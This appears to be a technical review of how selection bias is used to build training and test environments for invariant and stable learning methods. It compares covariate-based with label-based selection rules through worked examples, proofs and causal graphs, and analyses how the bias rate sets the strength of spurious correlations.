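# Using selection bias to build test environments for invariant learning under model misspecification

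## Environments, stable covariates and unstable covariates

Invariant learning methods are machine-learning methods that look for a predictive relationship that stays the same across data sources. Testing such a method requires several data sets in which one relationship holds steady while another changes. Researchers often create these data sets by discarding points from a large pool according to a rule. One rule can make a covariate correlate with the target in the remaining data even though the covariate has no influence on the target, and another rule applied to the same pool can reverse the correlation.

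In *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) selected training and test data from one pool of real car insurance data. Their models used details such as the person's sex, the vehicle's age, damage to the vehicle and the annual premium to predict whether the person would buy insurance. Sex correlated with buying in the training data, and the correlation was equally strong but reversed in the test data. Ordinary training gave a model that was accurate on the training data and much worse on the test data, although the two sets differed only in the rule used to select them.

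The same failure can happen without anyone arranging it. *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias* (Shen, Cui et al., 2017) describes a classifier that learns to recognise dogs from pictures mostly showing dogs on grass. It gives heavy weight to the grass and then fails to recognise a dog in the snow.

### Definitions

Let Y be the target and X the covariates, the quantities a model may use to predict Y. In *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020) define an environment as a joint distribution of X and Y. Two hospitals that treat different populations are two environments, even if the disease works the same way in both.

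Kuang and colleagues divide the covariates into two groups. For the stable covariates, S, the distribution of the target at a given value of S, written P(Y|S), is the same in every environment. In pictures of cats, the ears and whiskers would be stable covariates. The unstable covariates, V, have no effect on the target at any given value of S, but they may correlate with S, with Y or with both, and these correlations can differ between environments. P(Y|V) can therefore differ between environments too. Such a correlation between V and Y is called spurious.

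The phrase "at any given value of S" is needed because Kuang and colleagues allow V to cause S, as well as S to cause V or the two to be independent. If V causes S, V influences the target only through S, so a model with the right function of S gains nothing from V. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, also require S to be minimal, meaning that no proper subset of S predicts the expected value of Y as well as the full set of covariates does. Without that condition, S plus any part of V would also count as stable.

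The stable function f(S) is the expected value of Y given S. Everything that follows rests on one assumption about it, which Kuang and colleagues state for every environment as

E(Y | S = s, V = v) = E(Y | S = s) = f(s).

They point out that this holds if Y is independent of V given S. That independence gives only the first equality. It does not guarantee that f is the same function in every environment, which Liu and colleagues require separately. They assume that P(Y|S) does not change between environments (invariance) and that Y equals f(S) plus noise that is independent of all the covariates (sufficiency). In *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), the target takes only the values 0 and 1, so fixing its mean fixes its whole distribution. With a continuous target, the condition on the mean alone would let the spread of Y around f(S) vary, and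 a model's error could then rise or fall for reasons unrelated to V.

What the assumption leaves free is the joint distribution of S and V. In environment e, the distribution of all three quantities factors as

Pₑ(S, V, Y) = Pₑ(S, V) × P(Y|S),

and only the first factor carries the label e. Yu and colleagues use the standard name for this situation, covariate shift: the distribution of the covariates moves while the distribution of the target given the covariates stays put.

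A change in the first factor alone can change P(Y|V) enough to reverse the association between V and Y, as in this invented example. Let S, V and Y each be 0 or 1, and let Y equal S with probability 0.8, whatever V is. In environment A, V agrees with S for 90% of points at each value of V, so V agrees with Y with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. In environment B, V agrees with S for only 10% of points, and its agreement with Y drops to 0.26. Predicting that Y equals V is therefore usually right in A and usually wrong in B, while predicting that Y equals S is right 80% of the time in both.

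### Two ways to train a model

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the usual way to train a model, pools all the training points and picks the parameters with the lowest average loss. This objective does not distinguish correlations that will last from those that will not, so if V lowers the training loss, ERM gives V some weight. In the invented example this would do no harm, because V would not improve the predictions of a model with access to S and enough data. ERM does harm when the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent f(S), and V makes up for part of what is missing.

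Invariant learning also requires the predictor's relationship with the target to be the same across environments. Liu and colleagues call a function of the covariates invariant if, given its value, knowing the environment provides no further information about Y. The method should find the invariant function that carries the most information about Y. This normally takes training data from several environments, and the method can rule out only covariates whose relationship with Y differs between them. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures of cats and dogs. In both of two training environments, nine in ten cats are in water and nine in ten dogs are on grass. The photographer's signature, however, is Irma's on nine in ten cat pictures in one environment and Eric's on nine in ten in the other. Comparing the two environments shows that the signature is unstable. The background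 appears stable, and a model that relies on it will fail in any test environment where the cats are on grass.

Discarding V may not always be the right choice, although the definitions suggest it is. Kuang and colleagues (2020) assume that the data contain every stable covariate. If one is missing, an unstable covariate may serve as a proxy for it, and discarding the proxy reduces accuracy wherever the correlation still holds. For a small Gaussian model, *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) derives a rule for when to keep a proxy. When the only change is a shift in the mean of one variable, the rule always keeps the proxy, because such a shift changes how much the proxy helps but never makes it harmful. Tests that reverse the correlation between V and Y therefore measure performance under one particular, rather harsh kind of change.

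### Three error measures

One error figure from one test set cannot show whether a model is stable, so the tester computes the error separately in each of m test environments. Call the results E₁ to Eₘ. In regression they are usually root mean square errors. Kuang and colleagues introduced two summaries in 2018, and Liu and colleagues report a worst case as well:

- Average error: A = (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₘ) / m
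- Stability error: √( [(E₁ − A)² + … + (Eₘ − A)²] / (m − 1) )
- Worst-case error: the largest of E₁, …, Eₘ

The stability error is the standard deviation of the error across environments. Liu and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, call the three measures Mean_Error, Std_Error and Max_Error. In the invented example, where the error is the share of wrong predictions, the three measures have the following values.

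| Prediction | Error in A | Error in B | Average error | Stability error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y equals S | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| Y equals V | 26% | 74% | 50% | 34 points | 74% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

A coin toss has a perfect stability error, so a low stability error means little unless the average error is also low. Kuang and colleagues therefore tuned their 2018 models on the average error plus five times the stability error. The factor of five is a judgment about how much accuracy to give up for stability.

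All three measures also depend on which environments the tester chooses. With nine environments like A and one like B, the average error of predicting from V would fall from 50% to about 31%, while the worst-case error would stay at 74%. Average errors are therefore hard to compare between papers that use different test environments.

### Selection bias as a defect and as a tool

Statisticians treated selection bias as a problem long before anyone used it to build tests. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, treated the bias from a non-random sample as a form of omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a regression leaves out a relevant covariate, and used a two-stage estimator to correct for it. He applied his methods to a model of women's labour supply, where analysts see wages only for women who have jobs.

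In machine learning, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, describe the problem as follows. Points z = (x, y) come from a true distribution, and a variable s equals 1 if a point reaches the learner and 0 if it does not. The learner sees only the points with s = 1. Provided that every point had some chance of getting through, the learner can undo the bias by giving each training point the weight

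Pr[s = 1] / Pr[s = 1 | z].

A point that had a one in ten chance of being selected gets five times the weight of a point that had a one in two chance, but the learner has to estimate these chances. A common assumption is that selection depends only on x, not on the label y. With discrete data, the learner can then estimate the chance for each x from the fraction of unlabelled points with that x that were selected. Shen and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the learner knows neither the form of the bias nor anything about the test data.

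Someone who builds environments by selection specifies the selection rule, Pr[s = 1 | z], instead of estimating it. In the 2020 paper by Kuang and colleagues, the rule has one adjustable parameter, the bias rate r, which sets the strength and direction of the correlation between V and Y. One value of r gives the training data, and a range of other values gives the test environments. The goal of learning also changes. In the setting of Cortes and colleagues, the test points come from the true distribution, so the learner can correct towards it. In a selection-based test, each test set is also biased in its own way, and the learner is not given the selection rule. The learner therefore cannot reweight towards a known test distribution and has to find f(S) instead.

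### Why researchers use synthetic data

With real-world data, nobody can be certain which covariates belong in S. The car insurance test combines data from real people with an artificial correlation, and a person's sex may have some real bearing on whether they buy insurance. If it does, a method that ignores sex discards useful information but would still score better on the test for doing so.

With synthetic data, the tester knows the true coefficients. In their 2020 experiments, Kuang and colleagues drew the covariates from Gaussian distributions and computed the target as a weighted sum of the stable covariates (with weights 1/3, −2/3, 1, −1/3 and so on), plus the product of the first three stable covariates, plus noise, so the true weight of every unstable covariate is zero. They then summed the absolute differences between the estimated and true coefficients, separately for the stable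 covariates S and the unstable covariates V. The sum for V shows how much weight a method wrongly puts on unstable covariates, before anyone runs it on a test environment. The tester also knows the size of the noise, and therefore the lowest prediction error any method could reach.

When Kuang and colleagues went on to predict particulate air pollution from the weather in ten US states, they could not check their estimated coefficients, because the true coefficients of variables such as humidity and wind speed are unknown. They could still report the prediction error for each state. Even with synthetic data, coefficients can be compared only if the target is at least partly linear. Yu and colleagues also generate targets with a randomly initialised neural network, and for those they compare only prediction errors.

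### Where the construction comes from

In 2018, Kuang and colleagues posed the stable prediction problem for binary data. The goal is to use one training environment to find a model with a small average error and a small stability error across unknown environments. They created their environments by selection. Their 2020 paper moved to continuous data, added model misspecification and gave the selection formula that later authors adopted. At about the same time, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019) studied misspecified linear models in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, but they set the correlations among the covariates directly when generating the data, without discarding any points. Both groups proposed decorrelation reweighting, which weights the training points to make the covariates uncorrelated, either before or while fitting a model.

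Liu and colleagues applied the 2020 formula to invariant learning in 2021, using training data that mix two environments. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) groups the work of Shen, Kuang and Liu as "stable learning". Yu and colleagues were still using the formula in 2025, with the same range of bias rates. Peng Cui of Tsinghua University co-authored the Kuang, Shen, Liu and Yu papers. Much of the evidence therefore comes from one circle of researchers, who designed both the tests and the methods that do well on them.

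## When selection leaves the stable relationship unchanged

A selection-based test should change how V relates to Y while keeping P(Y|S) the same as in the pool. If the selection rule uses only the covariates, P(Y|S) cannot change. If the rule uses the realised target Y, P(Y|S) usually changes, and even when it doesn't, V becomes useful for predicting Y at a given value of S.

### Selecting on the covariates

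Suppose that in the pool V has no bearing on Y at any given value of S, so that P(Y|S, V) = P(Y|S). For each point the tester draws a variable K, which equals 1 if the point stays in the data and 0 if it goes. Under covariate-based selection, the chance of staying is some function w of S and V alone:

Pr(K = 1 | S, V, Y) = w(S, V).

Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the target among the points that stay:

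P(Y | S, V, K = 1) = P(Y | S, V) × Pr(K = 1 | S, V, Y) / Pr(K = 1 | S, V).

The numerator and denominator both equal w(S, V), so they cancel, leaving P(Y|S, V), which equals P(Y|S) by assumption. This does not depend on V, so averaging over V does not change it, and P(Y | S, K = 1) = P(Y|S).

The tester discards points at random among those that share the same S and V. If 1,000 points have identical covariates and 800 of them have Y = 1, a rule that keeps one in ten leaves about 100 points, of which about 80 have Y = 1. The rule changes how many points remain for each combination of S and V, but not the distribution of Y within a combination.

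The proof holds for any w above zero. Where w is zero, no points remain, so we cannot observe the relationship there. The proof also holds for any dependence between S and V in the pool, so it covers all three causal arrangements that Kuang and colleagues allow.

P(Y|V), on the other hand, does move. Among the remaining points it is an average of P(Y|S) over the values of S that occur together with a given V:

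P(Y | V, K = 1) = Σₛ P(Y | S = s) × P(S = s | V, K = 1).

Selection changes the weights in this average. If w favours points where V is close to f(S), a high V in the remaining data signals a high f(S), and therefore a high Y. (The distribution of S alone usually moves as well.)

Covariate-based selection is also the only kind that leaves P(Y|S, V) unchanged. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) credits earlier work by Zadrozny and Hein with the observation that selection produces covariate shift if it is independent of the label given the features, and proves the converse for class labels. The converse follows from Bayes' rule, because P(Y|S, V) stays the same only if, at those values of S and V, the chance of staying is equal for every value of Y that can occur.

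The proof first establishes that selection leaves P(Y|S, V) unchanged. P(Y|S) also stays unchanged, but only because V is irrelevant to Y given S in the pool. Suppose instead that at S = 1 the target is 1 with probability 0.9 if V = 1 and 0.7 if V = 0, with V a fair coin. Then P(Y = 1 | S = 1) is 0.80 in the pool. Keeping nine points with V = 1 for every one with V = 0 raises it to 0.88, and the opposite rule lowers it to 0.72. The tester can rule out this dependence on V in synthetic data, but has to assume it is absent in real data.

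### Selecting on the target

Now let the chance of staying depend on V and on the realised target, as w(V, Y). The same use of Bayes' rule gives

P(Y | S, V, K = 1) = P(Y | S) × w(V, Y) / Σᵧ w(V, y) P(y | S).

In this case, selection multiplies P(Y|S) by a factor that depends on V and does not cancel, so V carries information about Y even when S is fixed.

A binary example shows how large the effect can be. As in the earlier invented example, Y equals S with probability 0.8. In the starting pool, S and V are independent fair coins, so V agrees with Y half the time. A covariate-based tester keeps a point with probability 0.9 if V agrees with S and 0.1 otherwise. A label-based tester uses the same two probabilities but compares V with Y. The table covers the points with S = 1, which are about 500 of every 1,000 in the pool. The points with S = 0 give the same results with 0s and 1s swapped.

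| V | Y | Points in the pool | Left after comparing V with S | Left after comparing V with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

After covariate-based selection, Y is 1 for 180 of the 225 points with V = 1 and for 20 of the 25 points with V = 0. Both shares are 80%, so V doesn't help predict Y once S is known. The remaining data match environment A of the earlier example, where V agrees with Y for 74% of points only because it agrees with S.

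After label-based selection, V agrees with Y for 90% of points, and P(Y = 1 | S = 1) is still exactly 0.8 (200 out of 250). A tester who checked only P(Y | S) would wrongly conclude that the construction had worked, because Y still depends on V once S is known. At S = 1, Y is 1 for 180 of the 185 points with V = 1 (97%), but for only 20 of the 65 points with V = 0 (31%). The best prediction from S and V together is that Y equals V, which is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for predicting that Y equals S.

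V can therefore still help predict Y when P(Y|S) is fixed. In the label-based data, even a correctly specified model with unlimited training points will predict from V, and if the tester reverses the rule for the test set, the model will be right 10% of the time. Predicting from S would be right 80% of the time in both sets, so the test does separate stable from unstable predictors. However, it does so for a different reason, because ERM now fails even when the model is correctly specified.

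This happens because label-based selection sorts points by their noise. In the pool, Y disagrees with S for one point in five. Among the points with S = 1 and V = 0 that remain after selection, it disagrees for 45 out of 65. Kuang and colleagues described the general problem in 2018. If V correlates with the noise in Y, V will help predict Y within one environment, but the relationship may differ in the next.

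Reweighting cannot fix the problem either. In the same paper, Kuang and colleagues prove that if the weights make all the covariates independent, Y and V become independent too, but their proof assumes that P(Y|S, V) equals P(Y|S). In the binary example, suitable weights make the four combinations of S and V count equally, which removes the link between S and V. In the covariate-based data, the weighted share of points with Y = 1 is then 50% at either value of V. In the label-based data, it is 83% at V = 1 and 17% at V = 0, because most of the link between V and Y there does not come through S.

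Label-based selection leaves P(Y|S) unchanged here only because V happens to be a fair coin, which gives points with Y = 1 and points with Y = 0 the same overall chance of staying. If V were 1 for 70% of the pool, still independently of S, those chances would be 0.66 and 0.34, and P(Y = 1 | S = 1) would rise from 0.80 to 0.89. Under the reversed rule it would fall to 0.67. P(Y|S) would then differ between training and test data, which the tester wanted to avoid.

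### Continuous targets

With a continuous target, label-based selection normally moves P(Y|S) even when everything is symmetric. Let Y = f(S) + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² that is independent of S and V. The usual selection formula for continuous data lets the chance of staying fall exponentially with a distance. In its label-based version, with a positive bias rate r, the chance is exp(−c|Y − V|), where c = 5 ln|r|. Among the remaining points with S = s and V = v, the density of Y is then proportional to

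exp(−(y − f(s))² / 2σ²) × exp(−c|y − v|).

This density goes to zero at both ends, so its derivative integrates to zero. Writing that out and rearranging gives the mean:

E(Y | s, v, K = 1) = f(s) + cσ² × [Pr(Y < v) − Pr(Y > v)],

where the two probabilities refer to the remaining points with these values of s and v. The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so selection shifts the mean by at most cσ², that is, by σ² times 5 ln|r|. Averaging over v cannot enlarge a shift, so the same limit holds for the mean of Y given S alone. For negative r, −V takes the place of V and the limit is the same.

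Kuang and colleagues write the noise in their 2020 experiments as N(0, 0.3). The 0.3 is presumably the standard deviation, because they report prediction errors of about 0.47, and with a variance of 0.3 no model should get below 0.55. With σ² = 0.09, the limit is 0.24 at r = 1.7, a bias rate they use for training, and 0.49 at |r| = 3, the most extreme value they test.

Kuang and colleagues did not select on Y in these experiments. If they had, with r = 1.7, the mean of Y at a point where f(s) = 0 would be about 0.24 for V = 1 and about −0.24 for V = −1. That gap is larger than the standard deviation of the noise, so a correctly specified model would give weight to V.

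The mean of Y given S alone would move less. If V is standard normal and independent of S, more values of V lie close to a target value near zero, so selection is more likely to keep that target value. The mean therefore moves towards zero, from 1 to about 0.93 and from 2 to about 1.87. In the remaining data, f would look slightly flattened, by an amount that depends on |r|. The spread of Y around its mean would shrink too. A model that used the exact f and left out V would then have different errors in different environments.

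All of these effects grow with the variance of the noise. Halving the standard deviation cuts the limit on the shift to a quarter. With no noise, Y is a function of S, so selecting on Y only selects on S.

### Which rule the published tests use

In 2018, Kuang and colleagues ran experiments with both kinds of rule. In the label-based experiments, they kept a point with probability r if V equalled Y and with probability 1 − r otherwise. The binary example uses the same rule with r = 0.9, while their training values were 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. They acknowledge that this selection violates their assumption and present it as a hard case in which their method has no strict guarantee. They also argue that controlling for S weakens the correlation between V and Y, which is true, but in the binary example the correlation only falls from 0.80 to 0.73.

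For the covariate-based experiments, they compared each unstable covariate with an alternating-sign sum of six stable covariates. As they point out, this keeps the assumption valid. But they also removed the noise from Y and changed the coefficients in its formula. Without noise, selecting on Y would also have satisfied the assumption. A difference in results between the two sets of experiments would therefore be hard to attribute to the selection rule.

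In the 2020 formula by Kuang and colleagues, a data point's chance of being kept depends on the distance between f(S) and V. They stated that they wanted to vary P(V|S) while preserving P(Y|S), and the proof above shows that the rule achieves this exactly. The tester can apply the rule because the tester wrote f.

Liu and colleagues use the same formula with f(S) in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, but explain that, for positive r, a point is more likely to stay if V is close to "its y". Someone who programmed the test from this explanation would get a label-based rule. The paper on a later, kernel-based extension of their method puts the realised y in the formula itself and states that P(Y|S) remains invariant across environments, which is not exactly true if Y has any noise. At r = −2.9, one of the bias rates in that test, the mean of Y given S could be off by as much as 5.3σ².

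How much this affects the scores depends on the noise. With noise as small as in the 2020 experiments, P(Y|S) would change only slightly, and a method that relies on S would probably still beat one that relies on V. The dependence of Y on V at a given S is the more serious problem, because it means V helps ERM predict Y even when S is known. A large gap between ERM and an invariant method could then come partly from the selection rule and not from misspecification, which the test is meant to measure.

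With real data, nobody knows f(S), so the tester cannot put it in the selection rule. In the car insurance test, Liu and colleagues used label-based selection, imposing the correlation directly between a person's sex and whether the person bought insurance. Even if sex had no influence on buying in the original data, it would help predict buying in the selected training data among people alike in every other respect, and ERM would be right to use it there. The test still shows what happens to a model when such a correlation reverses, but it provides little evidence about misspecification. To keep P(Y|S, V) fixed, a tester could select on sex together with a covariate that predicts buying, such as earlier damage to the vehicle. The correlation between sex and buying would then be weaker, because it could only arise through that covariate.

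### Selection in a causal graph

Causal graphs make the difference between the two rules visible. In such a graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, add a node for selection, with an arrow from every variable that affects whether a point enters the data. They call the node S. With K in its place, the two kinds of selection look like this when S and V are independent in the pool:

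- Covariate-based selection: Y ← S → K ← V
- Label-based selection: S → Y → K ← V

The remaining data contain only points with K = 1, so any analysis of them conditions on K. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) blocks the path. A collider, a variable at which two arrows meet (A → B ← C), blocks the path unless the analysis conditions on it or on one of its effects. If a set of variables blocks every path between two others, those two are d-separated by the set and therefore independent given it.

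In the covariate-based graph, K is a collider between S and V. Conditioning on K opens the path V → K ← S → Y, which creates the spurious correlation. The path runs through S, so conditioning on S blocks it. In the label-based graph, conditioning on K opens the path V → K ← Y. No covariate lies on this path, so conditioning on S does not block it.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a further mechanism that explains why P(Y|S) also changes. Y is itself a collider because both S and the noise influence it, although graphs often omit the noise. K is an effect of Y, so conditioning on K makes S and the noise dependent. Among the points that remain after selection, the noise no longer averages to zero at each value of S.

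By their main theorem, an analyst who knows the graph and has only the selected data can recover the original P(Y|X), for a set of covariates X, if and only if Y and K are independent given X. In the covariate-based graph, this condition holds for X = S, because the only path from Y to K runs through S. It also holds for S and V together, but not for V alone. In the label-based graph, it holds for no set of covariates, because an arrow runs directly from Y to K.

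P(Y|S) can be unrecoverable even when selection leaves it unchanged. In the binary example it stayed at 0.8 under label-based selection, but an analyst with only the selected data cannot know this. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this by constructing two populations that produce identical selected data, so no amount of it can tell them apart. In one, Y is a fair coin, and selection keeps points with one value of Y with probability α and the rest with probability β. The first value then makes up α/(α + β) of the selected data, which is 90% if α is 0.9 and β is 0.1. In the other, the first value makes up that same proportion of the whole population, and selection does not depend on Y.

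Selection on the outcome does preserve one quantity, the odds ratio, as Bareinboim and colleagues note. In the binary pool, the odds that Y = 1 are 4 to 1 at S = 1 and 1 to 4 at S = 0, a ratio of 16. At a given value of V, the label-based rule depends only on Y, so it should leave this ratio unchanged, and it does. At V = 1, the rule multiplies both odds by nine, to 36 to 1 and 2.25 to 1. In a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds, the coefficient of S would be correct, but V would get a large coefficient of its own because label-based selection has in effect added V to the true model.

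Assumptions about the form of the data can sometimes get around the theorem. Heckman's correction works because it assumes a linear model with normal noise. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) concludes that selection bias in its model of women's labour supply cannot be controlled for without stronger assumptions about functional form. *Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) covers some cases of outcome-dependent selection by restricting the possible distributions. Invariant learning methods generally do not correct for selection in this way, so a label-based test poses a problem they were not designed to solve.

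Label-based selection can occur in practice, though. Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, give the example of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study with an observational and a randomised part. Early analyses of the observational part suggested that combined hormone therapy protected women against coronary heart disease and stroke, while the randomised part showed an increased risk. Women who had started the therapy before enrolling, and had continued without an early adverse event, were more likely to be in the observational data. Treatment and outcome therefore both affected who was in the data, as V and Y do in the label-based graph, and this selection reversed the apparent direction of a real treatment effect.

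The covariate-based guarantee depends on two conditions. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) states them for prediction: a Bayes-optimal model, meaning the best possible one for its inputs, generalises under selection if those inputs d-separate the selection node from Y. Suppose the rule uses f(S), but the learner does not observe one of the stable covariates, S₃. The path Y ← S₃ → K then stays open, and V is informative about Y given the covariates the learner does observe. For this learner, covariate-based selection has much the same effect as label-based selection. This is one reason Kuang and colleagues need to assume that the data contain every stable covariate. Even with all the right inputs, a misspecified model does not meet the condition of Bayes-optimality.

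The choice of rule can also favour one family of methods over another. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) compares ways in which a spurious attribute can come to correlate with a label. One is the "selected shift", in which selection on the label and the attribute creates the correlation, and the causal features are independent of the attribute given the label. The label-based data in the binary example fit this description. Among points with Y = 1, nine in ten have V = 1, whether S is 1 or 0. The covariate-based data do not fit it, since nine in ten of these points have V = 1 if S = 1 but only one in ten do if S = 0.

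Some methods train a model so that its internal representation of the inputs is independent of the spurious attribute given the label. A model can satisfy this constraint while relying on S if the data are label-based, but on covariate-based data the constraint penalises the model for using S, which it should use. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single constraint of this kind is valid for every type of shift, and in their experiments the wrong constraint led to clearly lower accuracy than the right one. Two tests both called selection bias could therefore rank the same methods differently, just because one compares V with f(S) and the other compares V with Y.

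## How the bias rate sets the strength and sign of the correlation

The usual selection rule for continuous data comes from the 2020 paper by Kuang and colleagues. A point stays in the data with probability

Pr(keep) = ∏ |r|^(−5Dᵢ), where Dᵢ = |f(S) − sign(r) × Vᵢ|.

The product runs over the unstable covariates that the tester wants to correlate with the target. Kuang and colleagues choose a tenth of all covariates. The bias rate r lies either between 1 and 3, where sign(r) is 1, or between −3 and −1, where sign(r) is −1.

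With one chosen covariate and a positive r, D is the distance between V and f(S). A point with V equal to f(S) always stays, and each unit of distance divides a point's chance of staying by |r|⁵. That factor is 1.6 at r = 1.1, 7.6 at r = 1.5, 32 at r = 2 and 243 at r = 3. With a negative r, D is the distance between −V and f(S), so V and f(S) tend to have opposite signs in the points that stay. In both cases selection depends only on S and V, so P(Y|S) is unchanged, as shown earlier.

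At |r| = 1 the formula gives every point a probability of 1, so the whole pool stays and selection adds no correlation. For |r| below 1 it would give probabilities above 1. The neutral values of r are therefore 1 and −1, and the values between them are unusable. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the second training environment has r = −1.1, which gives a weak negative correlation between V and the target, about −0.25 by the calculation below.

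### Drawing a data set step by step

Liu and colleagues set out the sampling procedure in an appendix. With ten covariates, half of them stable, and V independent of S in the pool, it goes as follows:

1. Draw six independent standard normal numbers, Z₁ to Z₆, and compute five stable covariates as Sᵢ = 0.8Zᵢ + 0.2Zᵢ₊₁. Neighbouring stable covariates share one of the Z's, which gives them a correlation of 0.24.
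2. Draw five unstable covariates from a standard normal distribution, independently of S and of one another.
3. Compute f(S), which is a weighted sum of the stable covariates plus the product S₁S₂S₃, and add noise to get Y.
4. Compute the probability of keeping the point from r, f(S) and the chosen unstable covariate.
5. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1. Keep the point if u is no larger than that probability, and discard it otherwise.
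6. Repeat until enough points remain.

For a point with f(S) = 0.8 and V = 0.5, the distance at r = 1.7 is 0.3, and the point stays with probability 0.45. At r = −1.7 the distance is 1.3, and the probability drops to 0.03. The steps after step 3 don't use Y, so the tester could just as well draw Y only for the points that stay.

Kuang and colleagues also run versions in which S causes V or V causes S, changing only the first two steps. If S causes V, for instance, each unstable covariate is 0.8 times one stable covariate plus 0.2 times the next, plus standard normal noise. V may then correlate with f(S) before any selection, and a bias rate close to 1 or −1 leaves that correlation roughly unchanged.

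### From the bias rate to a correlation

Kuang and colleagues describe r qualitatively, saying that a larger |r| means a stronger correlation. We can calculate the correlation exactly in a simple case with one chosen covariate, where f(S) and V are independent standard normals in the pool. We start with a positive r.

The sum f(S) + V and the difference f(S) − V are then independent of each other, and each has variance 2. The rule depends only on the difference, so selection leaves the distribution of the sum alone. Write the difference as √2 × Z, with Z standard normal. The probability of keeping a point becomes exp(−a|Z|), where

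a = 5√2 ln|r|.

Among the remaining points, the density of Z is proportional to exp(−z²/2 − a|z|). Completing the square shows that |Z| now behaves like the excess of a standard normal variable over a, given that the variable exceeds a. Let m be the mean of a standard normal variable above a, which equals the standard normal density at a divided by the probability of exceeding a. The variance of Z after selection is then

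v = 1 + a² − a × m.

This starts at 1 when |r| = 1 and shrinks towards 0 as |r| grows. The sum still has variance 2, and the difference now has variance 2v. Since f(S) is half of the sum plus the difference, and V is half of the sum minus the difference, both have variance (1 + v)/2 and their covariance is (1 − v)/2. For a negative r, the same argument applies with −V in place of V. So for either sign

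correlation between V and f(S) = sign(r) × (1 − v)/(1 + v).

The share of the pool that survives is the average of exp(−a|Z|), which works out to √(2/π)/m.

| Size of r | Size of the correlation | Share of the pool kept | Variance of f(S) after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 63% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.72 | 25% | 0.58 |
| 1.7 | 0.81 | 20% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 16% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 10% | 0.52 |

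The correlation with Y itself is a little lower because Y contains noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation at r = 1.7 is 0.75 instead of 0.81.

Nearly all of the change in correlation happens at the low end of the scale. Raising r from 1 to 1.24 takes the correlation from 0 to 0.5, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 0.07. The correlation is above 0.72 for three quarters of the range from 1 to 3. If a tester spaces the test environments evenly in r, many will therefore have a strong correlation and few a weak or moderate one, and the average error will mostly reflect the strong ones. The choice of grid also makes some difference. The test grid of Liu and colleagues begins −3, −2.7, −2.3 in the main text and −3, −2, −1.7 in the appendix. In the simple case, the first list corresponds to correlations of −0.94, −0.93 and −0.90, and the second to −0.94, −0.87 and −0.81.

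### Why the same r means different things in different papers

The 5 in the exponent is arbitrary. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (2021) uses the same rule with a 10, which is equivalent to squaring r. A bias rate of 1.5 in that paper therefore equals 2.25 on the scale of Kuang and colleagues. With one chosen covariate, it would give a correlation of 0.90, where a 5 would give 0.72.

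The scale of f(S) also matters, because the rule compares f(S) with V directly. In the ten-covariate data of Kuang and colleagues, the coefficients imply that f(S) has a variance of about 1.56 in the pool, while V has a variance of 1. If we treat f(S) as normal with that variance, the correlation at r = 1.7 is 0.83 and the share kept is 18%, so the table is a decent guide to their main setting. These figures are approximate because the product S₁S₂S₃ gives f(S) heavier tails than a normal variable. Adding stable covariates adds terms to the sum. If the coefficients keep repeating, the variance is about 2.7 with 20 covariates and 4.9 with 40. Changing the number of covariates at a fixed r therefore also changes the strength of the correlation.

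Other versions depart much further from the simple case. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), the kernel-based extension mentioned earlier, multiplies the product term by five, which raises the variance of f(S) to about 12. V is almost never larger than 3, so it rarely gets close to an extreme target. At r = 1.5, a point has a one in three chance of staying if its target is 0, but only about one in 3,000 if its target is 5. Kuang and colleagues also try an outcome that contains exp(S₁S₂S₃) in place of the product. Then f(S) has no finite variance in the pool, and its typical value is near 1 instead of 0. Selection pulls V towards 1 when r is positive and towards −1 when r is negative, so the mean of V also differs between environments.

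Testers could avoid much of this by dividing f(S) by its standard deviation before applying the rule. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a different rule, where the chance of selection is a logistic function of either a weighted sum of variables or a second-degree polynomial in them. Before sampling, the experimenters rescale the weights so that the logistic function's input has a chosen standard deviation, whatever the number of features. The simplest option would be to report each environment's resulting correlation alongside r.

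### What else changes

Kuang and colleagues describe their environments as differing in P(V|S), and so do Yu and colleagues and *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*. That is true, but P(S) changes as well. Let k(s) be the average chance of staying for points with S = s, taken over the values of V that occur with it. After selection, the density of S is

P(S = s | kept) = P(S = s) × k(s) / (share of the pool kept).

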